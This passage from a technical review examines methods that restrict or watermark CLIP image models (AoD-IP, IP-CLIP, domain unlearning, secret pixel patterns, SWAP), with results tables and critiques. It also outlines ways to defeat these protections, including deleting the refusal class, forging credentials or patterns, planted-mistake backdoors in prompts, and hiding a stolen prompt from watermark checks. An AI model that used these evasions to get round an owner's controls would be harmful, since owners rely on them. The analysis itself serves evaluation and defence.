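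IP-CLIP's loss rewards any wrong answer on an unauthorised image, whereas AoD-IP gives the model a definite answer to learn. According to Hong and colleagues, methods with a definite target converge better than methods that maximise an error.

The bracket has an odd property. Both of its parts contain the same sum over all classes, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With $v$ for the image's vector, $t_k$ for the vector of class $k$ and $\tau$ for the temperature, what remains is

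$$
\ell(p_a, y) - \ell(p_a, U) = \frac{v\cdot t_U - v\cdot t_y}{\tau}
$$

For a picture of an alarm clock, the printed formula rewards the model for scoring "alarm clock" above "unauthorised" but not for scoring it above "desk lamp", so it hardly trains the model to tell the classes apart. The formula may contain a misprint, since the restricted models are as accurate on authorised images as ordinary adapted ones. Wang and colleagues introduce $\lambda$ in two separate equations, and the ordinary classification loss would keep its full weight without one of these. The value of $\lambda$ made little difference in a test on one pair of domains, where authorised accuracy stayed between 82.8% and 84.1% for values from 0.01 to 0.5.

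### Three requests to one model

Suppose an owner has trained AoD-IP on Office-Home with product pictures as the authorised domain and clipart as the unauthorised one. A customer submits a product picture of an alarm clock with the product credential. The credential matches the image's domain tokens, and the similarities might be 0.29 for "alarm clock", 0.22 for "desk lamp" and 0.21 for "unauthorised" (invented numbers). The model answers "alarm clock" and reports the image as authorised.

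The customer then submits a clipart alarm clock with the same credential. The projectors compute different tokens from the drawing, so the class vectors change. The similarities might now be 0.28 for "unauthorised", 0.22 for "alarm clock" and 0.17 for "desk lamp", so the model refuses. Without a credential, the prompt is incomplete and the software stops.

Later the customer buys a licence for ordinary photographs. The owner runs some photographs through the generator and sends a new credential, without changing the model's weights. In tests, the model reached 89.5% accuracy on Real-World photographs and 1.5% on clipart with the new credential, compared with 93.5% on product pictures and 2.3% on clipart with the original.

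### Results

The next table compares AoD-IP with four earlier methods, which Wang and colleagues adapted to CLIP. All used real examples of the unauthorised domain. The first three columns give the mean weighted score $W$, and the last two give the drops on Office-Home in percentage points.

| Method | $W$, Office-31 | $W$, Office-Home | $W$, Mini-DomainNet | Authorised drop | Unauthorised drop |
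|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | 72.67 | 31.77 | 30.22 | 6.55 | 46.80 |
| H-NTL | 69.69 | 33.03 | 33.62 | 19.38 | 69.34 |
| CUPI-Domain | 73.60 | 52.78 | 53.05 | 0.75 | 63.08 |
| IP-CLIP | 74.84 | 55.10 | 54.68 | 0.20 | 64.98 |
| AoD-IP | 79.27 | 63.47 | 58.49 | 0.13 | 74.57 |

AoD-IP has the highest score on all three collections, and its lead over IP-CLIP comes almost entirely from lower accuracy on the unauthorised domain. Its average accuracy there is 0.3% on Office-31, 8.1% on Office-Home and 13.4% on Mini-DomainNet, compared with 5.5%, 17.7% and 17.7% for IP-CLIP.

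On Mini-DomainNet, H-NTL lowers accuracy on unauthorised domains by 74.4 points, compared with 69.8 for AoD-IP, but it also lowers accuracy on the authorised domain. A model authorised for sketches fell from 80.7% to 42.0% on sketches. SOPHON does badly on both larger collections, but this comparison does not test resistance to further training, which is the main aim of *SOPHON* (2024).

The restriction works much better for some pairs of domains than for others. Models authorised for Real-World photographs still classified 24.3% of Art images correctly when trained against Art, but only 4.0% of clipart images when trained against clipart. The Art and Real-World pair is difficult for all seven methods in Wang and colleagues' full comparison, since each has its highest unauthorised accuracy on Real-World images when Art is the authorised domain.

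AoD-IP and IP-CLIP both separate DSLR from webcam photographs almost perfectly, even though the two domains are similar, so similarity alone doesn't explain the leaks. Art and Real-World are more varied than those two domains, so some Art images probably resemble Real-World images.

The summary tables understate the worst case. For each pair of domains in Office-Home, Wang and colleagues average the results of three models, one with its original credential and two with newly issued ones. The 24.3% for Art therefore appears as 16.8% in their main comparison. An owner who uses only one model could get the 24.3%.

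### Does the credential do the switching?

The table below shows average accuracies, in per cent, calculated from each model's results. The fourth column is for unrestricted CLIP models tested on a domain they were not adapted to.

| Collection | Authorised domain, original credential | New domain, new credential | New domain, unrestricted model | Unauthorised domain, original credential | Unauthorised domain, new credential |
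|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Office-Home | 86.0 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 84.4 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 13.9 | 13.2 |

A new credential works as well as the original one. On Office-Home, a model with the new credential scores about three points higher on the new domain than an unrestricted model, which is surprising if neither model trained on labelled images from that domain. The credential might convey something useful about the new style. But Wang and colleagues use "extended domain" both for the altered copies in training and for the real domains that later receive credentials, so it is unclear whether training included real images from those domains. If it did, the test would not show what happens with a domain the owner had never considered. Their description of the method says, however, that it introduces no external data.

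A more basic gap in the evidence is that these experiments test each new credential only on its own domain and on the one domain that the model learned to refuse in training. A model that ignored credentials and refused only clipart would produce the same pattern as the table, because it would accept product pictures with the product credential, accept photographs with the photograph credential and refuse clipart with either.

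The choice of credential has some effect on the model's answers to the same images. The model that classified 24.3% of Art images correctly with its Real-World credential classified only 3.3% correctly with a clipart credential and 4.0% with a product credential. But it remains unknown whether the model would work on product pictures for a customer with only a photograph credential. An owner who sells separate licences would need to know this, and could find out by testing every credential on every domain.

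The training objective gives little reason to expect such strictness. As described, every training prompt contains the authorised credential, so the model is never trained to accept another domain with that domain's credential, or to refuse the original domain when given another domain's credential. The published results without secret patterns in the images also don't include a test on an unauthorised domain that was absent from training.

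### Refusals and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues report how often the model correctly decides whether to accept an image. The rates range from 81.9% to 100%. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Collection | Authorised images accepted | Images from newly authorised domains accepted | Unauthorised images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Office-Home | 95.3 | 95.8 | 90.6 |
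| Mini-DomainNet | 92.2 | 92.7 | 85.5 |

On Mini-DomainNet, the model refuses nearly 8% of the images a customer has paid to use it on, but accuracy across all such images falls by only 0.26 points. An ordinary adapted model would therefore have to misclassify most of the refused images. Refusing them may even help the customer, who gets a warning instead of a wrong label.

Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer when they compute accuracy, which accounts for nearly all of the drop on unauthorised images. On Office-Home, the model accepts 9.4% of unauthorised images and correctly classifies 8.1% of the unauthorised total, so about 87% of its answers are correct. On Mini-DomainNet, the figure is about 93%. An ordinary adapted CLIP behind a separate filter would behave in much the same way. If the filter stopped 90.6% of unauthorised images and the classifier got 82.7% of the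 rest right, as unrestricted models do on average, accuracy on unauthorised images would be 7.8%.

This makes $W$ a poor basis for comparing AoD-IP with IP-CLIP. IP-CLIP always outputs one of the real classes, so it would sometimes be right by chance even if its answers carried no information. AoD-IP can reach 0% accuracy by refusing every image from the unauthorised domain, while its scores for the real classes can still be used to identify what the image shows.

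A customer with the model files could exploit this by deleting the class "unauthorised" and taking the highest remaining score. In the invented example, "alarm clock" at 0.22 would then beat "desk lamp" at 0.17. The loss terms for refusal lower the scores of the real classes, the most probable one fastest. This narrows the correct class's lead but doesn't reward reversing it. Wang and colleagues did not test the model with the extra class removed, so how much accuracy this would restore is unknown. That test would be simple and informative, and the comparison with IP-CLIP would be fairer if both models had to choose among the same classes.

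This matters little to an owner whose customers are honest. If someone submits a sketch by accident, a refusal is far more useful than IP-CLIP's confident label of "screwdriver". Wang and colleagues call earlier methods' responses opaque and unsafe for this reason, and AoD-IP is a real improvement here.

### Copying or replacing a credential

Wang and colleagues leave credential theft and replay out of scope, but these are the obvious ways to misuse a model whose files the customer holds. The credential is a list of numbers tied to a domain, not a person, so one customer can send it to another and it will work equally well for both. The owner also can't cancel it, because the model runs without contacting the owner. A customer who receives a second credential keeps the first, so in practice "switching" adds a domain to those already available.

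Keeping the generator secret may not prevent a customer from making new credentials either. A credential is a vector in the text encoder's input, like one of CoOp's context vectors. The customer has the rest of the model, so they could train a replacement the way CoOp trains its vectors, using a few labelled clipart images. This attack might fail if the domain tokens outweigh the credential, but that would also need testing.

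### Who designed and ran the tests

The same four researchers, Lianyu Wang, Meng Wang, Huazhu Fu and Daoqiang Zhang, wrote the papers on CUTI-Domain, CUPI-Domain, IP-CLIP and AoD-IP. They also designed $W$ and adapted the competing methods to CLIP. Their four methods rank in order of publication on all three collections. The three methods from other groups, NTL, H-NTL and SOPHON, rank lowest on Office-Home and Mini-DomainNet.

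This is not evidence of unfair testing, because researchers usually keep developing a method until it beats their previous one, and methods designed for convolutional networks may adapt badly to CLIP. But the competing methods' performance depends on how much effort went into adapting and tuning them, and a research group knows its own methods best.

Independent tests cover only the older methods. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) reproduced NTL and CUTI-Domain on a small VGG network. Both initially lowered accuracy on the unauthorised domain, and CUTI-Domain reduced accuracy on the authorised domain less than NTL did. Hong and colleagues' benchmark also supports Wang and colleagues' finding that H-NTL greatly reduces authorised-domain accuracy on Office-Home.

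Wang and colleagues found CUPI-Domain slightly better than CUTI-Domain on every collection. In the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, however, CUPI-Domain collapsed on Office-Home, and CUTI-Domain was the best of five methods overall. Both results may be correct, since the studies used different networks, but the ranking evidently doesn't carry over from one setting to another.

No one appears to have independently replicated IP-CLIP or AoD-IP. The code for AoD-IP is public, and Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single 24 GB graphics card, so another group could repeat them without expensive hardware.

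## Making CLIP forget chosen image styles

IP-CLIP and AoD-IP were designed to protect an owner's product, whereas Kawamura and colleagues proposed approximate domain unlearning (ADU) for safety. In their example, a self-driving car should not mistake a drawn car on an advertisement for a real one. An operator chooses which domains CLIP should keep and which it should forget, then trains it to fail on the forgotten ones. This is the same task as target-specified non-transferable learning, where the kept domains are called authorised and the forgotten ones unauthorised.

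IP-CLIP changes the class vectors, whereas Kawamura and colleagues change the image's vector. They train eight prompt vectors in each of the first nine layers of the image encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and keep the class vectors that CLIP computes from "a photo of a" and the class name. They train on eight labelled images per domain, which presumably means eight per class, as is usual in few-shot work.

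### Why the usual recipe falls short

Methods for making CLIP forget a class commonly combine two losses. On the data to keep, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. On the data to forget, it is the cross-entropy against a target that gives all $C$ classes the same probability:

$$
L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p(k \mid v)
$$

For Office-Home's 65 classes, this loss has a minimum of 4.2, reached when all the probabilities are equal. It is 8.6 when the model gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally among the others. Like H-NTL's loss, it needs no cap and trains the model to give uninformative answers instead of wrong ones.

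Forgetting becomes difficult when the domains overlap in CLIP's vector space. In the extreme case, a photograph and a drawing of an alarm clock have the same vector, so the model has to give both pictures the same probabilities. If both losses have equal weight, the best compromise is halfway between the two targets, with about 51% for "alarm clock" and 0.8% for each of the other 64 classes. The model therefore still classifies both pictures correctly, but with less confidence.

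CLIP's domains overlap less completely than that, but the results fit the pattern. When Kawamura and colleagues used the recipe to make CLIP forget one of Office-Home's four domains, accuracy on that domain was still 60%, compared with 74% for untouched CLIP. Training with the forgetting loss alone, using images from only one domain, cut accuracy on the other three to 2.8%, barely above chance, which shows how closely the domains are linked.

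### A loss that separates domains and prompts that fit the image

Kawamura and colleagues therefore add a loss that pushes the domains apart. A small classifier, a single layer on top of the image vector, gives a probability $q(d \mid v)$ to each domain $d$. For $n$ training images with vectors $v_i$ and domains $d_i$, the full loss is

$$
L = L_{\text{keep}} + L_{\text{forget}} - \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(d_i \mid v_i) - \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2
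$$

The third term rewards image vectors that make the domain easy to identify. The last term rewards a large distance between the domains' vectors, measured by maximum mean discrepancy as in NTL, here squared and averaged over all pairs of domains. The weights are $\gamma = 30$ and $\lambda = 10$. Neither term depends on an image's class. Together they separate the drawn clock's vector from the photographed clock's, so that the forgetting loss can act on the drawn clock without affecting the photographed one.

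Images with the same domain label can vary widely in style. Office-Home's Art domain, for example, includes pictures that look like photographs, cartoons and sketches, so one fixed set of prompts may not suit them all. The second addition is a generator that makes extra prompts for each image. It sits in a middle layer of the image encoder and uses attention, with the learned prompts as queries and the image's patches as keys and values. The next layer receives the new prompts along with the ordinary ones. The generator adds 1 GB of memory and less than a minute of training. The whole procedure takes about nine minutes on Office-Home with one workstation graphics card.

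### Results

The table gives averages over every choice of one domain to forget. The combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the kept domains and error on the forgotten one.

| Collection | Training | Accuracy on kept domains (%) | Error on forgotten domain (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Usual recipe | 79.96 | 39.88 | 52.59 |
| | With prompt generator | 83.55 | 44.05 | 56.41 |
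| | With separating loss | 74.51 | 51.72 | 60.82 |
| | With both | 77.93 | 64.34 | 69.96 |
| Mini-DomainNet | Usual recipe | 85.15 | 49.40 | 62.07 |
| | With prompt generator | 85.46 | 51.64 | 64.06 |
| | With separating loss | 78.00 | 70.87 | 74.23 |
| | With both | 78.32 | 73.06 | 75.56 |

The separating loss accounts for most of the forgetting and also causes the drop in accuracy on the kept domains. Adding the generator to the separating loss raises error on the forgotten domain by over 12 points on Office-Home and by about two points on Mini-DomainNet.

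The combined score doesn't fully show how much accuracy ADU loses on the domains it is meant to keep. On Office-Home, CLIP with the same kind of prompts, trained only for accuracy on the kept domains, scores 86.2% on those domains and 83.1% on the other one. Compared with this baseline, ADU has an authorised drop of 8.3 points and an unauthorised drop of 47.4, which gives a weighted score $W$ of about 30. IP-CLIP scores 55.10 on Office-Home, but each IP-CLIP model had only one domain to keep and one to block.

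ADU can also keep one domain and forget the other three, which is closer to the situation of an owner who authorises only one domain. On Office-Home, accuracy is then 72.2% on the kept domain and 19.2% on the forgotten ones. On Mini-DomainNet, the corresponding figures are 75.0% and 16.1% in the main results but 78.0% and 13.9% in the ablation, for what should be the same experiment.

How well a model forgets varies between domains. The model meant to forget Office-Home's Real-World photographs still classifies 55.5% of them correctly, while the one meant to forget clipart classifies 15.1% of clipart correctly. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder to forget because they dominate CLIP's training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since forgetting lowers accuracy on Mini-DomainNet's real photographs from 87.9% to 32.1%. Office-Home's Real-World images may be harder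 to separate from its Art and Product images, many of which are photographs or look like them.

The fourth collection is the full DomainNet. Averaged over the six choices of one domain to forget, accuracy on that domain falls from 58.1% for untouched CLIP to 22.8%. (The paper's summary gives untouched CLIP an error of 28.16%, but this is its error on clipart alone.)

How well CLIP-style models forget a domain seems to depend on the base model as well as on the images. On ImageNet, where the two domains are photographs and black-and-white sketches, the usual recipe produced 96.4% error on the forgotten domain, and the full method, which includes a separating loss, raised this only to 96.7%. With SigLIP as the base model, the usual recipe reached only 41.2% error on the same images. The full method reached 98.7%, but also lowered accuracy on the kept domain from 63.3% to 48.4%.

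The test closest to the self-driving example covers seven kinds of vehicle in Mini-DomainNet. The reported accuracy after training is 84.4% on real images and between 14% and 22% on the three drawn or painted domains. However, the figures for CLIP before training are identical to those for all 126 classes, so it is doubtful that the comparison covers only vehicles. Mislabeling a drawing could also be as dangerous as labeling it correctly, because a self-driving car may still brake if the model mistakes a drawn car for a real bus. The operator would want the model to have low confidence on drawings so that the software can ignore them, and accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

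Good results also require domain labels. When the goal was to forget three Office-Home domains, error on those domains (higher is better) fell from 80.8% to 52.7% when 30% of the training images had no domain label. Using a classifier to guess the missing labels raised the error only to 56.0%.

### Classes left out of the training

All these tests use the same classes as training. An operator can't collect drawings of everything that might appear on a billboard, so forgetting should extend to classes not used in training. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026) trained ADU on only some of the classes and tested it on all of them. They compared it with their own method, which changes weights in the image encoder. The table shows accuracies on Mini-DomainNet, in per cent, with one domain forgotten.

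| Share of classes in training | ADU, kept | ADU, forgotten | Weight editing, kept | Weight editing, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.5 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 34.0 |
| 50% | 49.3 | 19.7 | 75.4 | 20.1 |
| 75% | 67.3 | 23.4 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
| 100% | 81.5 | 27.9 | 76.8 | 14.4 |

The last row is an independent replication of ADU, and it agrees well with the original results. The other rows show a serious weakness in ADU, whose accuracy on the kept domains is close to the share of classes used in training, as if the model had almost stopped predicting any other class. ADU also lowers CLIP's accuracy on other datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to between 28% and 39% after ADU made CLIP forget clipart, paintings or sketches.

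Udupa and colleagues say that ADU leaves the unwanted style easy to recognise for classes outside the training set. Their figures suggest that the model instead forgets too much, since accuracy on the forgotten domain is lowest when training covers the fewest classes. They blame the maximum mean discrepancy term, which they argue shifts all image vectors in a direction that depends on the training classes. This is plausible, but they did not test ADU without that term, and CoOp, which does not use it, also loses accuracy on unseen classes.

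Their own method first measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight, using the average squared gradient. It then changes only the weights for which this sensitivity is at least about 1.9 times as high on the forgotten images as on the kept ones. Training combines the usual reward for errors with a loss that moves each forgotten image towards the most similar kept image of a different class. The method works well on Mini-DomainNet, but with a quarter of Office-Home's classes it still leaves 53.3% accuracy on the forgotten domain. ImageNet accuracy falls by 6 to 15 points, much less than with ADU. Like IP-CLIP, the method may confuse classes so consistently that its errors still reveal the correct class.

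When Kawamura and colleagues trained CLIP's weights along with the prompts, accuracy on the kept domains fell to 2%, and they concluded that prompts are more reliable. But weight editing works in the present experiment with a learning rate of 0.00001, so the earlier collapse probably came from the training settings, as with full fine-tuning for ordinary classification.

### Forgetting a class instead

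Making CLIP forget a whole class is easier than making it forget a style. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) reports that accuracy on each of seven ImageNet classes, including castles and school buses, fell to 0.0%, while average accuracy on the rest fell by at most about two points. In *Recursive CLIP* (2026), small adapters on several CLIP-style models lowered average accuracy on forgotten classes from 73–89% to 4–15%.

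A class has a name, and the text encoder turns that name into a direction in the vector space. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, use this to forget classes without any images or training. They edit the image encoder's final layer so that its output has no component along the directions of the unwanted names. For a single name with unit vector $u$, an image vector $v$ becomes

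$$
v' = v - (v\cdot u)\,u
$$

and its similarity with the name is zero.

The same method would probably have the opposite effect on a style. Removing the "sketch" direction would remove the information that a picture is a sketch, making the vector of a drawn dog more like that of a photographed one. To forget a style, the model has to keep detecting it and use that information to make its answers worse for images in that style.

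Forgetting one class in one style is also difficult. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer, 2026) studied this with a small network rather than CLIP. When they trained the network to misclassify sketched tigers simply by raising its error on them, it also misclassified every tiger in photographs, clipart and paintings.

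### Suppressed or removed?

"Unlearning" usually means bringing a model close to what it would have been without certain training data. By that definition, a model that has unlearned drawings may still classify them correctly. Ahmed and colleagues retrained their network without sketched tigers, and it still recognised 80% of them, because it had seen other tigers and other sketches. The CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained without drawings or paintings also classified such images with accuracy well above chance. *Black-Box Forgetting* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training samples from preventing recognition. Despite its name, ADU aims to prevent recognition.

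A model can also retain knowledge of a class despite low accuracy on it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary classifiers with a linear probe. This is a new final layer, which they trained on the network's fixed features using labelled images of all classes. After one common method made a network forget a CIFAR-10 class, its accuracy on that class was 0%, but the probe reached 92.5%, close to the original network's 94.0%. Changing only the final layer was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

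However, a high probe score alone does not prove that a network has retained information about a class. A network that Gao and colleagues trained without the class reached 77.4% with the same kind of probe, because features learned from other classes also help to recognise new ones. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the same type of network and the same images, but its network trained without the class reached only 45.1%, compared with 70% to 83% for several methods that had reduced accuracy to zero. Probe results should therefore be compared with those from a retrained network tested in the same way.

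IP-CLIP leaves CLIP's image vectors intact. ADU changes them only by adding prompts to an encoder whose weights stay the same, so anyone who has the files can delete the prompts and get the original CLIP back. Kawamura and colleagues show for a few examples that the encoder's attention moves away from the objects in images in the forgotten styles. They do not report a probe to test whether the changed vectors still identify the class.

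Even without a probe, the model's answers partly reveal the class. On Office-Home, ADU with one forgotten domain still classifies 36% of the forgotten images correctly, over 20 times the chance level. Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on the purpose. The operator of a self-driving car needs only reliable behaviour and has no reason to delete the prompts, but an owner who hands the model to a customer has to assume that the customer might delete them.

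## Secret patterns that approve data or prove ownership

The restrictions described so far depend on existing differences in style between images. An owner can also create a difference by adding the same faint pattern of pixels to some images and training the model to treat them as a separate domain. This boundary is much sharper than one based on style, because an image either has the pattern or doesn't.

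Wang and colleagues proposed two opposite uses for such a pattern in their 2021 work on NTL. In an ownership check, the model works on ordinary images but fails when the pattern is present, whereas the pattern would not make an unrelated model fail. In applicability authorisation, the model works only on images with the pattern, which marks them as approved.

### A pattern that makes the model fail

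For the ownership check, the owner adds the pattern to copies of the authorised images and uses those copies as the unauthorised domain in the existing training method. On MNIST digits, NTL's accuracy was 98.9% without the pattern and 10.2% with it, about chance. An ordinary network scored 99.5% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on IP-CLIP and on CLIP versions of two earlier methods. The table gives percentage accuracy on Office-Home's product pictures.

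| Model | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapted CLIP | 94.0 | 90.5 |
| NTL | 92.5 | 60.5 |
| CUTI-Domain | 93.0 | 31.0 |
| IP-CLIP | 92.8 | 2.0 |

Over all 11 domains in the three collections, IP-CLIP averages 4.2% with the pattern and 86.9% without it. The 86.9% is almost the same as for ordinary adapted CLIP, so the hidden weakness barely affects honest users.

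Suppose the owner suspects that an online service runs a stolen copy of the product model. To test this, the owner submits five product pictures with the pattern and needs to see only the predicted labels. The stolen model would get all five wrong about 90% of the time. An ordinary adapted CLIP would do so about once in 130,000 attempts, if its errors are independent.

Like other proofs of ownership, this check can't prevent theft. It also gives anyone who discovers the pattern an easy way to make the model fail. The check proves little unless the owner registered the pattern beforehand, because an attacker can often find an alteration that makes another person's model fail. An attacker might also defeat the check by reusing saved class vectors, the untested attack on IP-CLIP's restriction, because the pattern would then no longer affect the prompt.

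### A pattern that makes the model work

For applicability authorisation, the patterned images become the authorised domain. The unauthorised domain contains the same images without the pattern, along with generated or altered copies, both with and without it. The patterned copies are meant to teach the model that the pattern alone is not enough to authorise an image.

In NTL's tests on five collections of digits, accuracy averaged 94.5% on patterned images from the authorised collection and 13.1% on everything else, including patterned images from the other collections. Some networks did better than that on certain unauthorised images. The network authorised for patterned MNIST-M images classified 42.7% of patterned MNIST images correctly, and the one authorised for patterned SYN-D images got 33.7% of SYN-D images without the pattern right.

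Wang and colleagues score the CLIP versions by

$$
D = A_a \times (A_a - A_u)
$$

where $A_a$ is accuracy on patterned images from the authorised domain and $A_u$ is average accuracy on unauthorised images, including those from the same domain without the pattern. As in the weighted score $W$, the first factor enters as a fraction. Unlike $W$, the score makes no comparison with an unrestricted model, so it depends heavily on how easy the domain is. A perfect restriction would score about 90 on a domain where the model is 95% accurate, but only 56 where it is 75% accurate.

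The next table gives the mean score on each collection and the two accuracies for Office-Home, in per cent. The figures come from the comparison in Wang and colleagues' paper on AoD-IP.

| Method | $D$, Office-31 | $D$, Office-Home | $D$, Mini-DomainNet | $A_a$, Office-Home | $A_u$, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 36.50 | 38.79 | 36.39 | 73.3 | 23.7 |
| SOPHON | 66.17 | 50.21 | 49.35 | 74.1 | 8.0 |
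| IP-CLIP | 58.78 | 53.89 | 48.39 | 76.0 | 7.0 |
| AoD-IP | 69.39 | 58.64 | 56.59 | 77.5 | 3.8 |

AoD-IP is ahead on all three collections, though counting refusals as wrong answers again helps it. SOPHON beats IP-CLIP on two of the three, although it did far worse than IP-CLIP on the larger collections in the tests without patterns.

The pattern helps IP-CLIP reject unauthorised images when the owner has no real images from the unauthorised domains. Without a pattern, target-free IP-CLIP still classifies most unauthorised images correctly on the two larger collections. With the pattern, it classifies only 7.0% correctly on Office-Home and 11.2% on Mini-DomainNet. The model can reject any image that lacks the pattern, so it doesn't have to recognise every style it should reject.

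The restriction lowers accuracy on approved images. IP-CLIP reaches 63.0% on patterned Amazon pictures, whereas unrestricted CLIP scores 79.4% on plain ones. A model that kept the 79.4% accuracy and failed on every unauthorised image would score 63.0 on $D$, while IP-CLIP scores 37.5. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the lost accuracy, since $D$ would rise only to 39.7 if IP-CLIP failed on every unauthorised image. The Office-31 tests are small, but sampling error doesn't explain the loss, because accuracy also drops from 75.0% to 57.0% on Office-Home's clipart.

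The model must accept a patterned picture but reject the same picture without the pattern, or with the pattern and slightly different colours. This combination is a more likely cause of the accuracy loss than the pattern hiding part of the picture or training against altered copies alone. In the ownership test, adding the pattern to Amazon pictures lowered ordinary adapted CLIP's accuracy by only 1.3 points. Target-free IP-CLIP, which trains against altered copies, lost 0.4 points on Amazon. Refusals don't explain the loss either, since AoD-IP accepts every patterned clipart image in its Office-Home test and still labels only 56.3% of them correctly.

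A customer could also copy the pattern. Anyone who has the same picture with and without the pattern can subtract one version from the other, and averaging many patterned pictures would probably reveal a fixed pattern too. Wang and colleagues said in the NTL paper that they had not tried to make the pattern hard to forge. The customer could then add the pattern to clipart. This mostly failed in the digit tests, but those networks already transferred poorly. IP-CLIP uses only altered copies to learn to reject patterned images in other styles, and such copies were poor substitutes for real styles in the target-free tests. It might therefore give good answers on patterned clipart, and the description of its test does not mention such images.

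So the pattern is better suited to preventing accidental misuse than to stopping a determined customer. A company could have its approved cameras add the pattern, and the model would then fail by default on pictures from elsewhere. If the model runs on the company's own server, a cryptographic signature attached to each approved file would be safer, because nobody can forge it without the key, and it would not reduce accuracy.

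### Marking a prompt through planted mistakes

The owner of a learned prompt may want to know whether an online service is using a copy of it. *Are You Copying My Prompt?* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for visual prompts, which here are trained pixels around the edge of an image that let a fixed classifier perform a new task. The owner adds a block of alternating black and white pixels to some training images and labels them all as one chosen class. The prompt learns the normal task and also learns to misclassify images with the block as that class.

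To check a suspected copy, the owner submits images with the block and tests statistically whether the service returns the chosen label more often than chance errors would explain. Like the IP-CLIP check, this requires only the labels the service returns. Ren and colleagues tested it on three image classifiers but not on CLIP.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *SWAP* that planting mistakes is a poor way to prove ownership of CLIP prompts. They adapted three existing attacks that plant mistakes in CLIP, but these almost completely failed on prompts, probably because a prompt has so few trained parameters. Their own version succeeded at least 97% of the time, but it left a trigger that anyone could exploit. Someone could also falsely claim to own an unrelated prompt, because images altered to fool plain CLIP often fooled adapted models too.

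Fingerprinting methods, which compare prompts without planting anything, did no better. Yang and colleagues trained two prompts on separate images from the same dataset, Caltech101, and all three fingerprinting methods they tried wrongly identified one prompt as a copy of the other.

### SWAP: a secret order of made-up classes

SWAP (sequential watermarking for soft prompts) hides the mark among classes that no user would ask about, without changing the model's answers. The owner invents a few class names, by default "Target 1" to "Target 4", and picks a secret order for them. Training then makes CLIP rank the names in that order for every image.

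Let $z_i$ be the image's similarity with the $i$-th name in the secret order, divided by the temperature. With $n$ names, SWAP adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

$$
L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max\big(0,\ \varepsilon-(z_{i+1}-z_i)\big)
$$

The experiments use $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The second term is zero once each name scores at least 0.5 higher than the one before it. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, this is a difference of only 0.005 in cosine similarity, so similarities of 0.150, 0.155, 0.160 and 0.165 would be enough. If the correct class has a similarity of 0.28, its probability is about 100,000 times that of the highest-ranked invented name, so the prediction doesn't change.

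To check a service, the verifier adds the four names to the list of classes, submits 100 images and reads off the four probabilities for each. The distance $d$ between the observed and the secret order is the sum of the differences in rank. Swapping two neighbours gives a distance of 2, a complete reversal gives 8, and random orders average 5. A one-sided t-test then asks whether the mean distance $\bar d$ is below 0.5:

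$$
t = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\bar d - 0.5)}{s}
$$

where $m$ is the number of images and $s$ is the standard deviation of the distances. The verifier calls the prompt a copy if the p-value, the probability of a result at least this low when the true mean is 0.5, is at most 0.01. With 100 images, this requires the exact secret order on at least 84 of them.

Yang and colleagues tested SWAP on the usual 11 collections with CoCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC. The marked prompts gave the secret order for 99.8% to 99.9% of images on average. Marking the prompts lowered average accuracy by at most 0.4 points on seen classes and 1.1 on unseen ones. When they trained the prompts on ImageNet photographs and tested them on drawings, the secret order still appeared for over 99.8% of images. An owner could therefore detect a copied prompt on a domain that the licence doesn't cover, but SWAP doesn't stop the prompt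 from working there.

### How often SWAP accuses the wrong prompt

Four names have 24 possible orders, so an unrelated prompt should match the secret order about 4.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues trained 33 unmarked prompts, one for each combination of method and collection, and found average match rates of about 3%, with a p-value of 1 in every case. They also tested marked prompts on four names that the owner had not used. The highest match rate was 15.3%, for CoCoOp on flowers, which is far below the 84% needed for an accusation but contradicts their statement that all such rates were below 10%.

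The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the 100 images as independent. The match rates of the unmarked prompts range from 0.05% to 8.4%, which is too wide a spread if each image produced a random order, so some orders are evidently more likely than others for a given prompt across many images. In the extreme case, an unrelated prompt would rank the four names the same way every time and have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the secret order on all 100 images. None of the 33 prompts came close to doing so, but even if each had a 1 in 24 chance, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no false match among them.

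An owner can easily reduce this risk by using more names. Six names have 720 possible orders, and Yang and colleagues report that the mark still works as the number of names grows.

A dishonest developer might also try to claim someone else's prompt by altering images until they produce a chosen order. Images altered using plain CLIP produced that order in only 4% to 16% of cases on other people's prompts. This is weak evidence that the prompts resist false claims, because the attack did no better on plain CLIP. In a second, more informative test on Caltech101, images altered using two known prompts produced the chosen order in 89% to 98% of cases on those prompts, but in at most 7% on a third prompt.

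### Hiding a stolen prompt from SWAP

SWAP's ownership check requires a service that accepts new class names and returns their probabilities. A thief can avoid the check by returning only the top label or offering a fixed list of classes. With CoOp, the thief could even delete the prompt after computing the class vectors.

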